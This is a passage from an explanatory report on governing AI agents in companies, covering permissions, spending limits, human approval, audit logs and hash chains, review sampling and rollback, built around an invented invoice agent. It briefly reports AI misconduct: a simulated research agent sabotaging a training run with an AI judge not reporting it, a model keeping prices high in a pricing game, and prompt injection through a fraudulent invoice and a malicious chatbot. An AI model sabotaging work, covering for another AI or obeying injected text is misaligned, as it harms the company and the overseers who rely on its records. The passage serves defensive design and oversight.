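If any answer is no, a sanction is unlikely to be fair. It would also deter very little, because the person could not have acted differently or could not have known that they should. These conditions resemble existing rules, though they are not themselves a legal standard. Under the Acas Code, employers should make rules clear and establish the facts before disciplining anyone. Article 26 requires the company to ensure that people who oversee high-risk AI have training, authority and support.

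Suppose the accounts department adds an approval step to the invoice agent. One Friday a clerk starts a run, and the agent prepares 240 payments, including three duplicates created after time-outs. A supervisor has 40 minutes to approve the batch before the bank's deadline, or ten seconds per payment, but checking one against the ledger takes about a minute. His screen labels each duplicate a "retry after failed payment". In March the finance director read a test report showing that the agent resends payments after time-outs, and she postponed the repair to save money. The clerk, the supervisor and the finance director all know that the company must check the ledger before resending a payment.

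| Person | Information and time | Power to stop it | Is discipline fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk (user) | No. Her screen did not show the time-outs. | Yes. She could cancel the run. | No |
| Supervisor (approver) | No. A full check would take four hours, and the screen was misleading. | Formally. He could reject the batch. | Probably not |
| Finance director (executive) | Yes. She had the report and several months. | Yes. She could suspend the agent or pay for the repair. | Yes, after a hearing |

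The supervisor's case is the difficult one, because he knew he had not checked the payments. If the company had told him to reject any batch he couldn't review, and had accepted his earlier rejections, he should have rejected this one. But if the last supervisor to miss the bank's deadline got a reprimand, this supervisor was formally allowed to refuse but not free to do so in practice. An investigator should find out what happened on earlier Fridays before deciding.

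Small changes to the facts would change the other results. If the clerk had seen an alert about the time-outs and let the run continue, the answer to all three questions would be yes for her. If an engineer had withheld the March report from the finance director, the investigation should turn to the engineer.

The test should count what a person would have known by doing their job properly, because excusing anyone who lacked information could reward executives for avoiding it. A finance director who approves an agent that makes payments, and never asks how it handles failed ones, has neglected part of her job. For the same reason, the inquiry should not stop at the most junior person. If the supervisor had only ten seconds per payment, the company can apply the three questions to whoever set that timetable.

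A stricter rule would hold users and approvers to account whatever their circumstances, in the hope of making them more careful. It might work where they can slow the agent down or get better information. Otherwise, they can protect themselves only by rejecting everything or keeping quiet about mistakes. Kruger points out that employees will want to know whether they could face consequences for something an agent did. In surveys by her company, Ethisphere, about a quarter of employees already doubted or disagreed that disciplinary rules apply equally to everyone.

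Sometimes nobody will meet all three conditions. The company may still have to compensate the injured party and answer to a regulator, and the accountable owner still has to explain what happened and correct it. If a manager feels that someone ought to be punished and punishes a person who had no control over the agent, the next person will be less likely to report a fault. More than a third of the executives in the Workato survey already expected their organisations to try to resolve a serious incident without disclosing it, according to Estado de Minas.

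## Permissions that limit what an AI agent can do

The finance director in the previous example could have prevented all three duplicates with a payment system that rejects a second payment for the same invoice number. She would not have had to rely on the clerk, the supervisor or the agent. Limiting permissions makes an action impossible, while deterrence only discourages it, so the limit works as well on an agent with nothing to lose as on a clerk who fears for her job.

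Deterrence does have the advantage of also working in situations nobody foresaw. A clerk who wants to avoid a warning may hesitate over an odd-looking invoice even if no rule mentions it. Permissions can't produce that hesitation. Even if a system refuses every action that nobody has explicitly allowed, an agent with permission to pay £4,800 can pay any invoice for that amount that passes the checks, however odd it looks.

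The guidance on agent permissions is recent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reached version 1.5 in May and gives detailed practical guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed in February to apply existing identity standards to agents. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST is still inviting comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and has yet to issue a final guideline. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST specialists, describes companies repeating decades-old security mistakes, such as sharing passwords and granting far more access than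 a job needs.

### One payment request from start to finish

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the week's approved invoices. In a well-designed system, the agent first signs in under its own identity. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, linking that identity to a person or department, and keeping all agent identities in one register. If the agent used the clerk's password instead, the bank's records would show her making every payment, and nobody could later tell her payments from the agent's.

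The agent then needs authority from someone. The clerk can make payments of up to £10,000, and she delegates part of that authority to the agent, which can pay approved invoices from existing suppliers, up to £5,000 each, today only. Under IMDA's rule of thumb, she can't give the agent more authority than she has herself. The system records the delegation, so each payment record shows which agent made the payment and on whose behalf.

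Next, a credential service issues a token, a string of characters that the payment system accepts as proof of this authority. The token expires after ten minutes and works only for these payments. A permanent key would be quicker to set up, but NIST points out that anyone who finds one can use it, and that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs.

When the model outputs a request to pay a supplier £4,800, the request goes to a separate program that the model can't alter. This program compares the supplier, bank account, amount and invoice number with the company's records. If everything matches, it sends the payment. If the invoice is for £5,200, the program passes the request to the head of accounts. If the bank account differs from the one on file, it rejects the request.

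The first request passes, the bank's system times out, and the program marks the invoice as sent but unconfirmed. The agent then requests the payment again, as it did in the original case. The program finds the mark and blocks this request, and any further repeats, until the ledger shows what happened to the first payment.

A rule in the prompt only makes the second request less likely. In the simulated market described earlier, a written prohibition did not reliably change what the agents did. IMDA advises companies to block a tool at the system level instead of telling the agent not to use it, especially for riskier actions. It adds that prompt instructions tend to vary between users.

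Prompting the agent to check the ledger first is still useful, because the agent then makes fewer requests that the program has to refuse. Fixed rules can't define some risks, such as a tactless reply to a supplier. A company may need another model to judge the wording, and should monitor the results more closely because that judgement is less reliable.

### Seven controls

DeBardeleben gives a checklist of seven controls for agents that can change something outside the chat window. A company should choose among them according to the harm an agent could do. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent.

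| Control | Purpose | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege tools | Limit the damage from a bad action | It can pay existing suppliers but can't add one or change bank details |
| Sandboxed execution | Keep experiments away from live systems | It tries a new payment routine on a copy of the ledger with a simulated bank |
| Dual control | Require independent approval for sensitive actions | The head of accounts approves payments over £5,000 |
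| Immutable logging | Let people review what happened | The system stores each request and its authorisation where the agent can't edit them |
| Uncertainty gates | Stop actions when authority or context is unclear | The system refuses an invoice that matches two purchase orders |
| Rollback and stop | Reduce the cost of a bad action | Payments wait an hour before release, and staff can halt the run from outside the agent |
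| Continuous evaluation | Detect changes in behaviour over time | Staff simulate time-outs and false invoices every month |

Least privilege means granting only the permissions that the present task needs. This takes work because a permission such as "payment access" in accounting software may include the right to add a supplier, and somebody has to separate the two. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, does this for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the bank transfer, set at base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and account numbers, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. This description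 comes from the company itself and includes no figures on how often the checks blocked a payment.

How well dual control works depends on how different the approver is from the proposer. DeBardeleben warns that running the same prompt twice can preserve the same blind spot. He cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge with the same objection read the record and did not report the sabotage. To catch a duplicate payment, a program that searches the ledger is a better second check than another language model, because it uses different information.

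An uncertainty gate refuses an action unless somebody has clearly authorised it. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the human approver is unreachable, or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that the company's approval policies don't cover. DeBardeleben admits that this will sometimes be annoying but thinks it is often better than damage that goes unnoticed. However, an annoyed employee with a deadline may get round the refusal by giving the agent her own password. NIST warns that consumers will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one, and the same is probably true of office workers.

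### The most an agent can lose before someone stops it

Limits on value and rate let a company work out its worst case in advance. For an agent that pays out money, the loss before anyone intervenes can't exceed the smaller of these two amounts:

total budget

actions per hour × value limit per action × hours until stopped

Suppose a customer-service agent can issue up to 40 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and staff take three hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. The company could lose up to 40 × $200 × 3 = $24,000. A total refund budget of $5,000 would limit the loss to that amount, however long staff take to stop the agent. If the agent issued $200 refunds at the maximum rate, it would use up the budget after 25 refunds, or about 38 minutes.

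All instances of the agent have to share one budget, because ten instances with $5,000 each could lose $50,000. If a $5,000 budget renews every morning, a fault that nobody notices for a week could cost $35,000. A tight budget also blocks legitimate work. If the company owes customers $6,000 in refunds on a busy day, some customers will have to wait for a person.

The formula counts only the money the agent pays out, not the staff time spent fixing mistakes, lost customers, legal penalties, or the harm from disclosing private data. It also misses actions whose cost depends on what other people do next, such as posting a wrong price, a single action that costs nothing until customers see it.

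Entrepreneur reports a case of this kind at an unnamed American consumer electronics company. A marketing employee used AI to set and post prices, and a mistake in the prompt led it to list a flagship device at 85 per cent off. The price stayed up for three hours, more than 700 customers placed orders, and the customer-service team spent weeks dealing with the consequences. The source is again Leeron Walter, whose employer, Teramind, sells monitoring software and so has a commercial interest in such stories. The article includes no account from the electronics company.

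The company needed a price floor in the pricing system, such as a rule that blocks any price more than 20 per cent below list unless a second employee approves it. A limit on the number of actions would not have helped, because one price change was enough to cause the problem. Monitoring might have shortened the three hours, but orders arrived at an average of more than 230 an hour, so nearly 60 would have come in even if someone had responded within 15 minutes.

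The retailer whose AI sent 18,000 false emails needed a different permission, a limit on how many the AI could send per hour. The AI sent more than 3,000 an hour. A limit of 100 would have held the total to about 600 in the same period, and the first complaints might have reached someone before most of the messages went out.

### Approval by a person

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and for unusual behaviour. But requiring approval for everything would again leave a supervisor with 240 payments to review and ten seconds for each. NIST compares the problem to an attack on login systems in which a criminal sends someone sign-in requests until the person accepts one without thinking. An agent that constantly asks for access can similarly teach its users to click "allow". The comparison is plausible, but NIST provides no measurements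 of this effect.

Managers who checked an AI tool's drafts in a study by Wiles and colleagues caught 41 per cent of the errors. If payment approvers did only as well, 59 out of 100 bad payments would get through. A second approver whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reduce that to about 35, but two people are likely to miss the same well-disguised errors. Checking a payment is also a different task from checking a budget document, so these figures can't predict how well approvers will do, but they are a reason to test them.

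IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. Response times are useful mainly when they are too short for a proper review. A supervisor who approves 240 payments in 40 minutes can't have given each one the minute it needed. A long response time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, since the supervisor may have been doing something else.

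A company can also require fewer approvals. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

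Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, which seems optimistic. Staff can reset a password again, but a stranger who got in after the first reset may already have copied the files.

The remaining approval requests should give people the information they need to decide. The supervisor's screen could have replaced the misleading label with a warning that the bank had not confirmed the first payment and that approving this request might pay the supplier twice. That warning should come from the payment system's records rather than the model's explanation because, as IMDA cautions, a model's stated reasoning may not match what led to its action.

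### Widening an agent's authority

A new clerk might start with a £500 payment limit and get a higher one after a few good months. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar progression for AI agents, which move through four stages as their records show that they are reliable. An assisted agent makes recommendations and a person decides. A collaborative agent shares the planning and the work with people. Under supervised autonomy, the agent carries out limited tasks by itself and people review them. Under governed autonomy, it has more freedom, within limits that people set and can audit. Cheng and colleagues did not test the scheme, but they illustrate it with an agent that answers customers' emails.

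They also don't specify how much good work is enough. If an agent makes *n* payments without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. After 240 clean payments, that is 1.25 per cent, or three bad payments in the next 240, which is what the supervisor faced on Friday. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean payments.

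An agent's payment record is a good guide to its future performance only if future payments resemble past ones. If it has correctly handled three thousand small invoices from familiar suppliers, that is little evidence of how it will handle a £50,000 invoice from a new one. It is even less evidence of how the agent will handle fraud, because a fraudster looks for the kind of invoice the agent has not handled correctly before.

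An agent's record comes from a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, so it becomes weaker evidence when any of them changes. IMDA recommends reviewing an agent after changes to its model or tools, and allows a lighter review for minor changes such as refinements to a prompt. The lighter review seems too lenient for an agent that controls money or prices, since mistakes in instructions caused both of the incidents Walter described. It would be safer to return the agent to its starting limits after every change, including minor ones, and raise the limits again once it passes the relevant tests. This might take an hour of automated checks after a corrected typo, while a change of model might require another month in which the agent only prepares payments and the clerk makes them.

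For the clerk, a higher limit is partly a reward, and she may work carefully to earn it. The agent's limit only reflects how much evidence the company has about the agent and how well the company could contain a mistake. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, considered both when it introduced AI coding agents in October 2025. According to IMDA, GovTech first restricted the agents to its own employees and lower-risk systems, with no connections to outside tool servers. During that phase it prepared central logging and tested its safeguards. It then extended the agents to other agencies.

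### Valid permissions that serve the wrong person

Agents often run with all the access of the employee who created them. In an example from a healthcare governance professional quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, someone with access to patients' health information creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then get the information by asking the agent. To prevent this, the system has to check the rights of the person making each request as well as those of the agent's creator.

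A company can test for such leaks before it relies on an agent. IMDA describes a test at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Testers signed in with restricted accounts and asked indirect questions over several turns, such as asking about a hotel's revenue from an account cleared only for property data. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

An outsider can exploit an agent's permissions by writing text that the agent will process, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a line saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the agent should update them and pay today. The model receives this line in the same text as the clerk's instructions and may follow it. IMDA reports a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent operating a web browser sometimes followed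 instructions in a malicious chatbot's replies to open arbitrary web addresses.

Checking the agent's identity wouldn't stop this fraud, because it is the right agent and the clerk did authorise it to make payments. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on security guidance for agents, warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs. Narrow permissions help because, if the invoice agent isn't allowed to change bank details, any attempt to follow the fraudster's instruction will be refused. An employee can make genuine changes after phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

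Agents can also pass work to other agents. IMDA recommends that an agent generally not be able to transfer its authority, and NIST describes emerging standards for narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to another. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to convert a bill from euros, it should pass on the right to read that bill but not to pay it. Any helper that can spend money should draw on the same budget as the agent that called it. If each had its own £5,000 budget, an agent and three helpers could spend £20,000.

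The company can enforce these rules only on agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the invoice agent deals with a supplier's agent, the company can restrict what its own agent sends and accepts. But it can't see which other agents the supplier's agent contacts, so it has to rely on its contract with the supplier for the rest.

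### Revoking an agent's access

A company can easily leave an agent with some access after disabling its account. Suppose the manager of the refund agent disables its account at 2 pm. If the payment system checks only that a token is genuine and unexpired, a token issued at 1.55 pm will keep working until it expires. The "hours until stopped" in the loss formula therefore run until the last token expires. At $8,000 an hour and with no total budget, the company could lose another $192,000 if that token has 24 hours left, or less than $700 if it has five minutes left.

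Before every payment, the payment system could instead check with the credential service that the token is still valid. This closes the gap, but it slows payments down, and if the service fails, the system has to refuse all payments to stay safe.

Other credentials may also keep working after revocation. The agent may have passed tokens to its helpers, and copies of a permanent key may remain in old files. If the agent used an employee's password, the company has to change that too. A central register of agents and their permissions shows where to look, but it won't list a key that somebody copied by hand. Revocation also doesn't reverse a refund that the bank has already accepted, so the company has to recover the money in some other way.

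The manager can find many of these gaps by running a drill. At a quiet time, she can revoke the agent's access and then have an engineer try to issue a one-cent refund with each credential the agent has used.

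## Audit records and independent review

A manager can revoke an agent's access only if she knows something has gone wrong. She is likely to find out from a bank statement, a complaint or the agent's audit log. The log records what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result, and is kept outside the agent's control.

A clerk who knows that somebody checks a few payments every week takes more care over all of them. The prospect of an audit does not make the invoice agent more careful, so the company needs the audit for other reasons. The log shows whether the bank received one payment instruction or two, which the company must know before it asks a supplier for money back. A program that reads each log entry as it arrives can also stop the agent, for example by revoking its credentials when two payments for one invoice go through.

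The log can also record whose decision allowed a payment, which gives people a reason to take care. A finance director who expects her name to appear beside a postponed repair may think twice about postponing it. But this can also make people too cautious. Cranefield and Oren cite research finding that people who expect to be held to account become warier of change and take fewer risks.

### What to record

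SecureWorld's opinion piece *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) argues that an audit needs "evidence that existed at the time of the decision", not a reconstruction. An agent-auditing draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adds that the records must link what the user wanted, what the user delegated, what the system authorised and what the agent did. Here is an invented entry for the invoice agent's first payment of £4,800.

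| Field | Entry | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 1,847; 1 October 2026, 14:02:11 | Payment system |
| Instruction | "Pay this week's approved invoices" | Program that runs the agent |
| Delegating user | Accounts clerk 0312; existing suppliers only, up to £5,000 each, today | Credential service |
| Agent and model version | Invoice agent 3.2, instance 6; model version of 14 August; prompt version 14 | Program that runs the agent |
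| Inputs | Invoice 20717, with a fingerprint of the file | Program that runs the agent |
| Tool call | Pay £4,800 to supplier 0418, account ending 6620, for invoice 20717 | Payment system |
| Permission decision | Allowed: supplier, account, amount and invoice match | Payment system |
| Approval | Not required up to £5,000 | Payment system |
| Result | Sent; no confirmation from the bank by 14:02:41 | Payment system |

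The result field should read "timed out". An entry of "payment failed" would mislead an investigator, just as the screen misled the supervisor. The version field shows whether a run of mistakes began on the day the provider replaced the model.

An audit record can easily leave out the details of a tool call. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the minimum list of audit fields in another IETF draft includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. The head of accounts could not tell from two entries reading "payment made" whether the department had paid two invoices or one invoice twice.

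The last column matters most when somebody disputes an approval. In a case Zhao invented for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a person to authorise the recipient and the attachment beforehand through a separate server. One email went to a press address after somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's log contains no authorisation for it. If that log is complete, the email disproves the firm's claim. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click under someone's account.

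The firm had lost the server's log for another email in a storage migration. Zhao calls this case undecidable because the authorisation may have existed, so treating the missing record as a violation would be a mistake. Supporting the firm's claim takes far more evidence than disproving it, because the firm would need an independent record of every email and a matching authorisation for each. Even then, the records would not show what the approver had understood.

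### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Someone who wants to hide a duplicate payment may try to edit the log. A common defence uses hashes, which are short values that a program computes from data. Changing even one digit of the data should produce a different hash. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. The agent authorisation system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also includes a running number, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed value in place of a previous hash.

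For example, a toy hash chain might start at zero and, for each entry, multiply the previous hash by seven, add the amount in pounds and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,800 | 0 × 7 + 4,800 = 4,800 | 800 |
| 2 | £310 | 800 × 7 + 310 = 5,910 | 910 |
| 3 | £95 | 910 × 7 + 95 = 6,465 | 465 |

If somebody changes the first amount to £480, the hash of entry 1 should be 480, but the log still has 800, so the check fails. If they correct that hash too, entry 2 should have 670 instead of 910, and the check fails there. This toy version is easy to cheat because £5,800 gives the same hash as £4,800. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

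A person who controls the whole log can still hide a change by recomputing every later hash. In the toy log, the hashes would become 480, 670 and 785, and everything would match again. Deleting entry 3 is even simpler, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, therefore recommends keeping the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. The accounts department could email "3 entries, ending 465" to its outside accountants every evening.

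Another defence is to compute the hashes with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check detected all 500 attempts to tamper with such logs without the key, including deleting, reordering and forging entries. The test logs had only ten entries each, but the result follows from the mathematics as long as the key stays secret. This defence does not protect against an administrator who has the key.

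### Intact logs that are false or incomplete

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the program wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the program recorded everything.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records in coding agents' logs. The program that runs an agent's loop, or harness, usually writes the agent's log as well. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

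Records can also go wrong without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three together, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Similar gaps affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model, though every record looked complete. Across all the harnesses in the study, the researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

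They found the gaps by comparing each record with a second one that their test environment kept outside the harness. The invoice agent already has a second record, the bank statement, which the bank writes. An accountant should check the agent's log against the statement and the statement against the log. If a payment is on the statement but not in the log, the log may be missing an entry, or another user of the account may have made the payment. If an entry is marked "paid" but the statement shows no payment, the entry may be false.

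Dai and colleagues also measured how much the outside log helps. They altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to judge from the record alone whether somebody had changed it. By majority vote, people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the genuine ones. The most reliable model flagged 49 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. On a separate set of runs, a program that compared each record with the outside log caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. They had fixed the program's rules before those runs.

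Few companies can yet buy an agent framework that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks and found none that did. Language models made these judgements by reading the source code, and human annotators checked some of the study's other judgements but not these.

### The agent's explanation

When a manager asks the invoice agent why it paid twice, it might answer that it checked the ledger and found no sign of the first payment. She should check this against the tool record. If the record contains no ledger request between the two payments, and nothing suggests the record is incomplete, the agent's answer is false. If there is a request, the agent did consult the ledger, but that doesn't prove the result led to the second payment.

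Cheng and colleagues propose keeping the agent's stated reasoning in the log alongside its actions. The reasoning can help an investigator decide where to look, provided the log clearly marks which words came from the model. Readers are poor at keeping track of this distinction. In the *Hearsay* study, AI models reading the records were asked how much of the evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words, and they overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points.

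Unlike a clerk at a disciplinary hearing, an AI agent does not risk making things worse for itself by giving a false explanation, and questioning it further only produces more text to check. Reviewers can get much of the information from the log, but the accountable owner still has to explain what happened.

### How much of the log to read

Reviewing every payment would take the accounts department four hours a week, at one minute for each of 240 payments. Reviewing 5 per cent of them takes 12 minutes. Suppose reviewers choose a share *s* of actions at random and recognise a fault with probability *d* when they see one. They then catch any particular faulty action with probability *sd* and miss it with probability 1 − *sd*. If there are *k* faulty actions and the reviews are independent, they miss all of them with probability (1 − *sd*)^*k*, so

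chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*.

With *s* at 5 per cent and *d* at 50 per cent, *sd* is 2.5 per cent.

| Faulty actions | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 100 | 92% |

Small samples reveal frequent faults but often miss rare ones, so a sample would probably miss the three duplicates in the Friday batch. Any payment that could seriously harm the company therefore needs a check before it goes out.

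Doubling the detection rate, *d*, has the same effect as doubling the share of payments reviewed, *s*, because the two are multiplied together. Raising *d* by showing reviewers the bank statement beside each payment may cost less than having them read twice as many payments. A detection rate of 50 per cent is not especially pessimistic, since the managers who reviewed an AI tool's drafts in the experiment on "AI employees" did slightly worse.

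The 92 per cent is only the chance of finding at least one fault. With 100 faulty payments, reviewers would find two or three on average and then have to search for the rest.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The formula assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of recognising each fault. That is reasonable when 100 tired clerks make 100 different mistakes, but much less so when ten instances of the invoice agent, with the same model and instructions, all resend payments after a time-out.

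Suppose the log labels every duplicate "retry after failed payment". A reviewer who knows that this label can be wrong will catch every duplicate in the sample, and one who trusts it will catch none. If there is a 50 per cent chance of getting the first kind of reviewer, the formula becomes

*d* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*].

For 100 faults, this gives a chance of about 50 per cent instead of 92. The chance never rises above *d*, however many duplicates the agent pays, because the only uncertainty left is whether the reviewer understands the label.

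The company's sampling method can make matters worse. If reviewers read one complete weekly batch in every 20, and a bank failure puts all 100 duplicates into a single batch, they have a 95 per cent chance of missing them all. Reviewing 5 per cent of every batch greatly reduces that risk.

Identical faults are easier to find because a reviewer who finds one knows what to search for. A program can check the whole log for repeated invoice numbers in seconds, and can then run the same check every day. The company still needs a random sample, because a search finds only the faults that somebody has thought of.

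### Review over weeks and across agents

Some problems don't show up in any single payment. Suppose that in March the department raises the invoice agent's limit from £5,000 to £7,500 to reduce delays. In May it lets the agent add new suppliers, and in July the department starts deleting log entries after a month to save space. Each change has a sensible reason, but by August the agent can pay up to £7,500 to a supplier nobody has checked, and the log entries for that payment will be deleted by October.

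DeBardeleben recommends what he calls long-horizon auditing, which means checking whether a series of actions is extending the system's reach or making its work harder to reconstruct and undo. A quarterly review could compare the agent's current permissions with those the head of accounts originally approved, and look for changes in the pattern of payments. If payments just below the approval limit rise from 6 per cent of the total to 15 per cent, somebody may be splitting large invoices to avoid approval, or a supplier may have changed its prices.

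The review also has to cover agents that work together. SecureWorld warns that several agents can together cause harm even when each does only what it is permitted to do. For example, if one agent can change suppliers' bank details and another can pay suppliers, a fraudster who deceives the first can get money from the second. Neither agent's log would show anything improper by itself, but a reviewer can link the two actions if both agents record the same reference number for the supplier.

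### Why a second model may not be an independent reviewer

An AI model could read every entry in the log, raising *s* to 100 per cent. But if the reviewing model has the same blind spot as the agent, *d* for that fault may be close to zero, and reading more entries hardly helps.

Buying the second model from another company solves only part of the problem. DeBardeleben points out that models from different developers still share many weaknesses, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. If both models get their information through the same faulty tool, both can be wrong at once. In Dai and colleagues' study, models from three companies all overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers.

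According to DeBardeleben, a reviewer needs either a different task or independent information, and sometimes a separately built system. A second model has neither a different task nor independent information if it reads the invoice agent's log and judges whether each payment looks reasonable. A model that compares the bank statement with the supplier's own statement to check for overpayment has both. It will still make mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones as the agent.

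Human reviewers can lack independence too. The head of accounts should read the reviews because she answers for the agent, but she has some reason to hope they find nothing. Somebody outside her department should choose the sample and get the bank statement directly from the bank. The Acas Code's advice for one person to investigate a case and another to hear it follows the same principle.

### How long to keep the records

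Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. This duty starts at the same time as the Act's other duties for deployers, which is 2 December 2027 for a recruitment agent. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, the rules generally apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

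The invoice agent falls outside this duty, but six months would be a short period for it anyway, because a supplier may not notice a discrepancy until the end of the year. Every deployer also has to decide which records would prove a particular claim, such as that a person approved every payment. Zhao notes that Article 12 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, does not specify this.

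### Storage, privacy and unread logs

Storage costs little for an agent like this one. If each entry is a kilobyte, 240 payments a week produce about 12 megabytes of records a year. Keeping all the text that passes between the program and the model might take a thousand times as much, or 12 gigabytes, which still fits on a memory stick. An agent that works all day on long documents would produce far more.

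Loss of staff privacy is a more serious problem. The entry for one payment includes the clerk's number and the exact time. Several thousand such entries show when she starts work, how fast she works and when she takes breaks, and a manager could use a log meant for supervising software to discipline her for slowness. Zhao recommends that the independent record hold only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on who can see them and for how long. The company should also tell staff what it will use the log for, and use it for nothing else.

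Some log designs replace sensitive content with its hash. One draft format at the IETF does this with agents' inputs and outputs. An auditor who has an invoice can then confirm that it is the one the agent used, but hashing protects guessable information poorly. Someone who wants to know a colleague's salary could hash every figure from £20,000 to £100,000 and look for a match in the log, unless the system combines each salary with a secret value before hashing it.

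*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete old personal data without breaking the hash chain that reveals deletions from the log. The system computes the chain's hashes from a fingerprint of the sensitive content and stores the content itself separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its check, and the log still shows what the system decided about each request.

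A log that nobody reads is easy to keep and can still be valuable after an incident, as Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July intrusion suggests. But it won't stop an incident in progress. In the pricing game described earlier, one model kept its prices above the competitive level while the regulator only recorded them. An unread log also stops influencing staff, who soon notice that nobody asks about the entries. So the head of accounts has to set aside 12 minutes of somebody's working week for the weekly sample.

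## Rollback and the repair of what cannot be undone

When a reviewer finds that the invoice agent has paid a supplier twice, the department wants its £4,800 back, and penalising the agent will not recover it. A customer or supplier harmed by an agent likewise needs money, data or a correct record. The company can sometimes provide these by rollback, which means returning a system to its state before an action. Where that is impossible, a compensating action may help by offsetting the effect of the original action, for example through a refund or a correction notice.

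### What an agent's action leaves behind

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, classifies the effects of an agent's tools as reversible, compensatable or irreversible.

| Class | Example | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent overwrites a spreadsheet that has a version history | Restore the earlier version | Later edits that staff have to enter again |
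| Compensatable | The agent charges a customer £90 twice | Refund £90 | The customer's overdraft fee |
| Irreversible | The agent emails a salary list to a supplier | Ask the supplier to delete it and warn the staff | Somebody has read the list |

An action's class can change with time and with the recipient. A company can delete an email that is still in the outbox, but can't undo it once someone has read it. A duplicate payment is compensatable if it went to a regular supplier who will return the money, and often irreversible if it went to a fraudster. A company that classes its agent's payments should allow for recipients who won't return the money.

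Disclosure of information is the hardest harm to repair. *Meta's rogue AI agent triggered a two-hour security breach* (Drecksler) describes an incident that gave engineers unauthorised access for nearly two hours. Meta could end the access, but it couldn't make anyone forget what they had seen. The company said that no user data was mishandled, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Records of who opened which file can show whether there is anything to repair.

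### Ways to take an action back

The simplest method is to keep earlier versions. Neon, which supplies databases to the software-building service Replit, stores every change to a database. To go back three days, the system creates a branch, a second version of the database that starts from its state at that point. The user can inspect the branch before restoring anything. Neon typically keeps up to seven days of history. If the accounts department relied on such a history and found a fault after 11 days, it could no longer use it to restore the data from before the fault.

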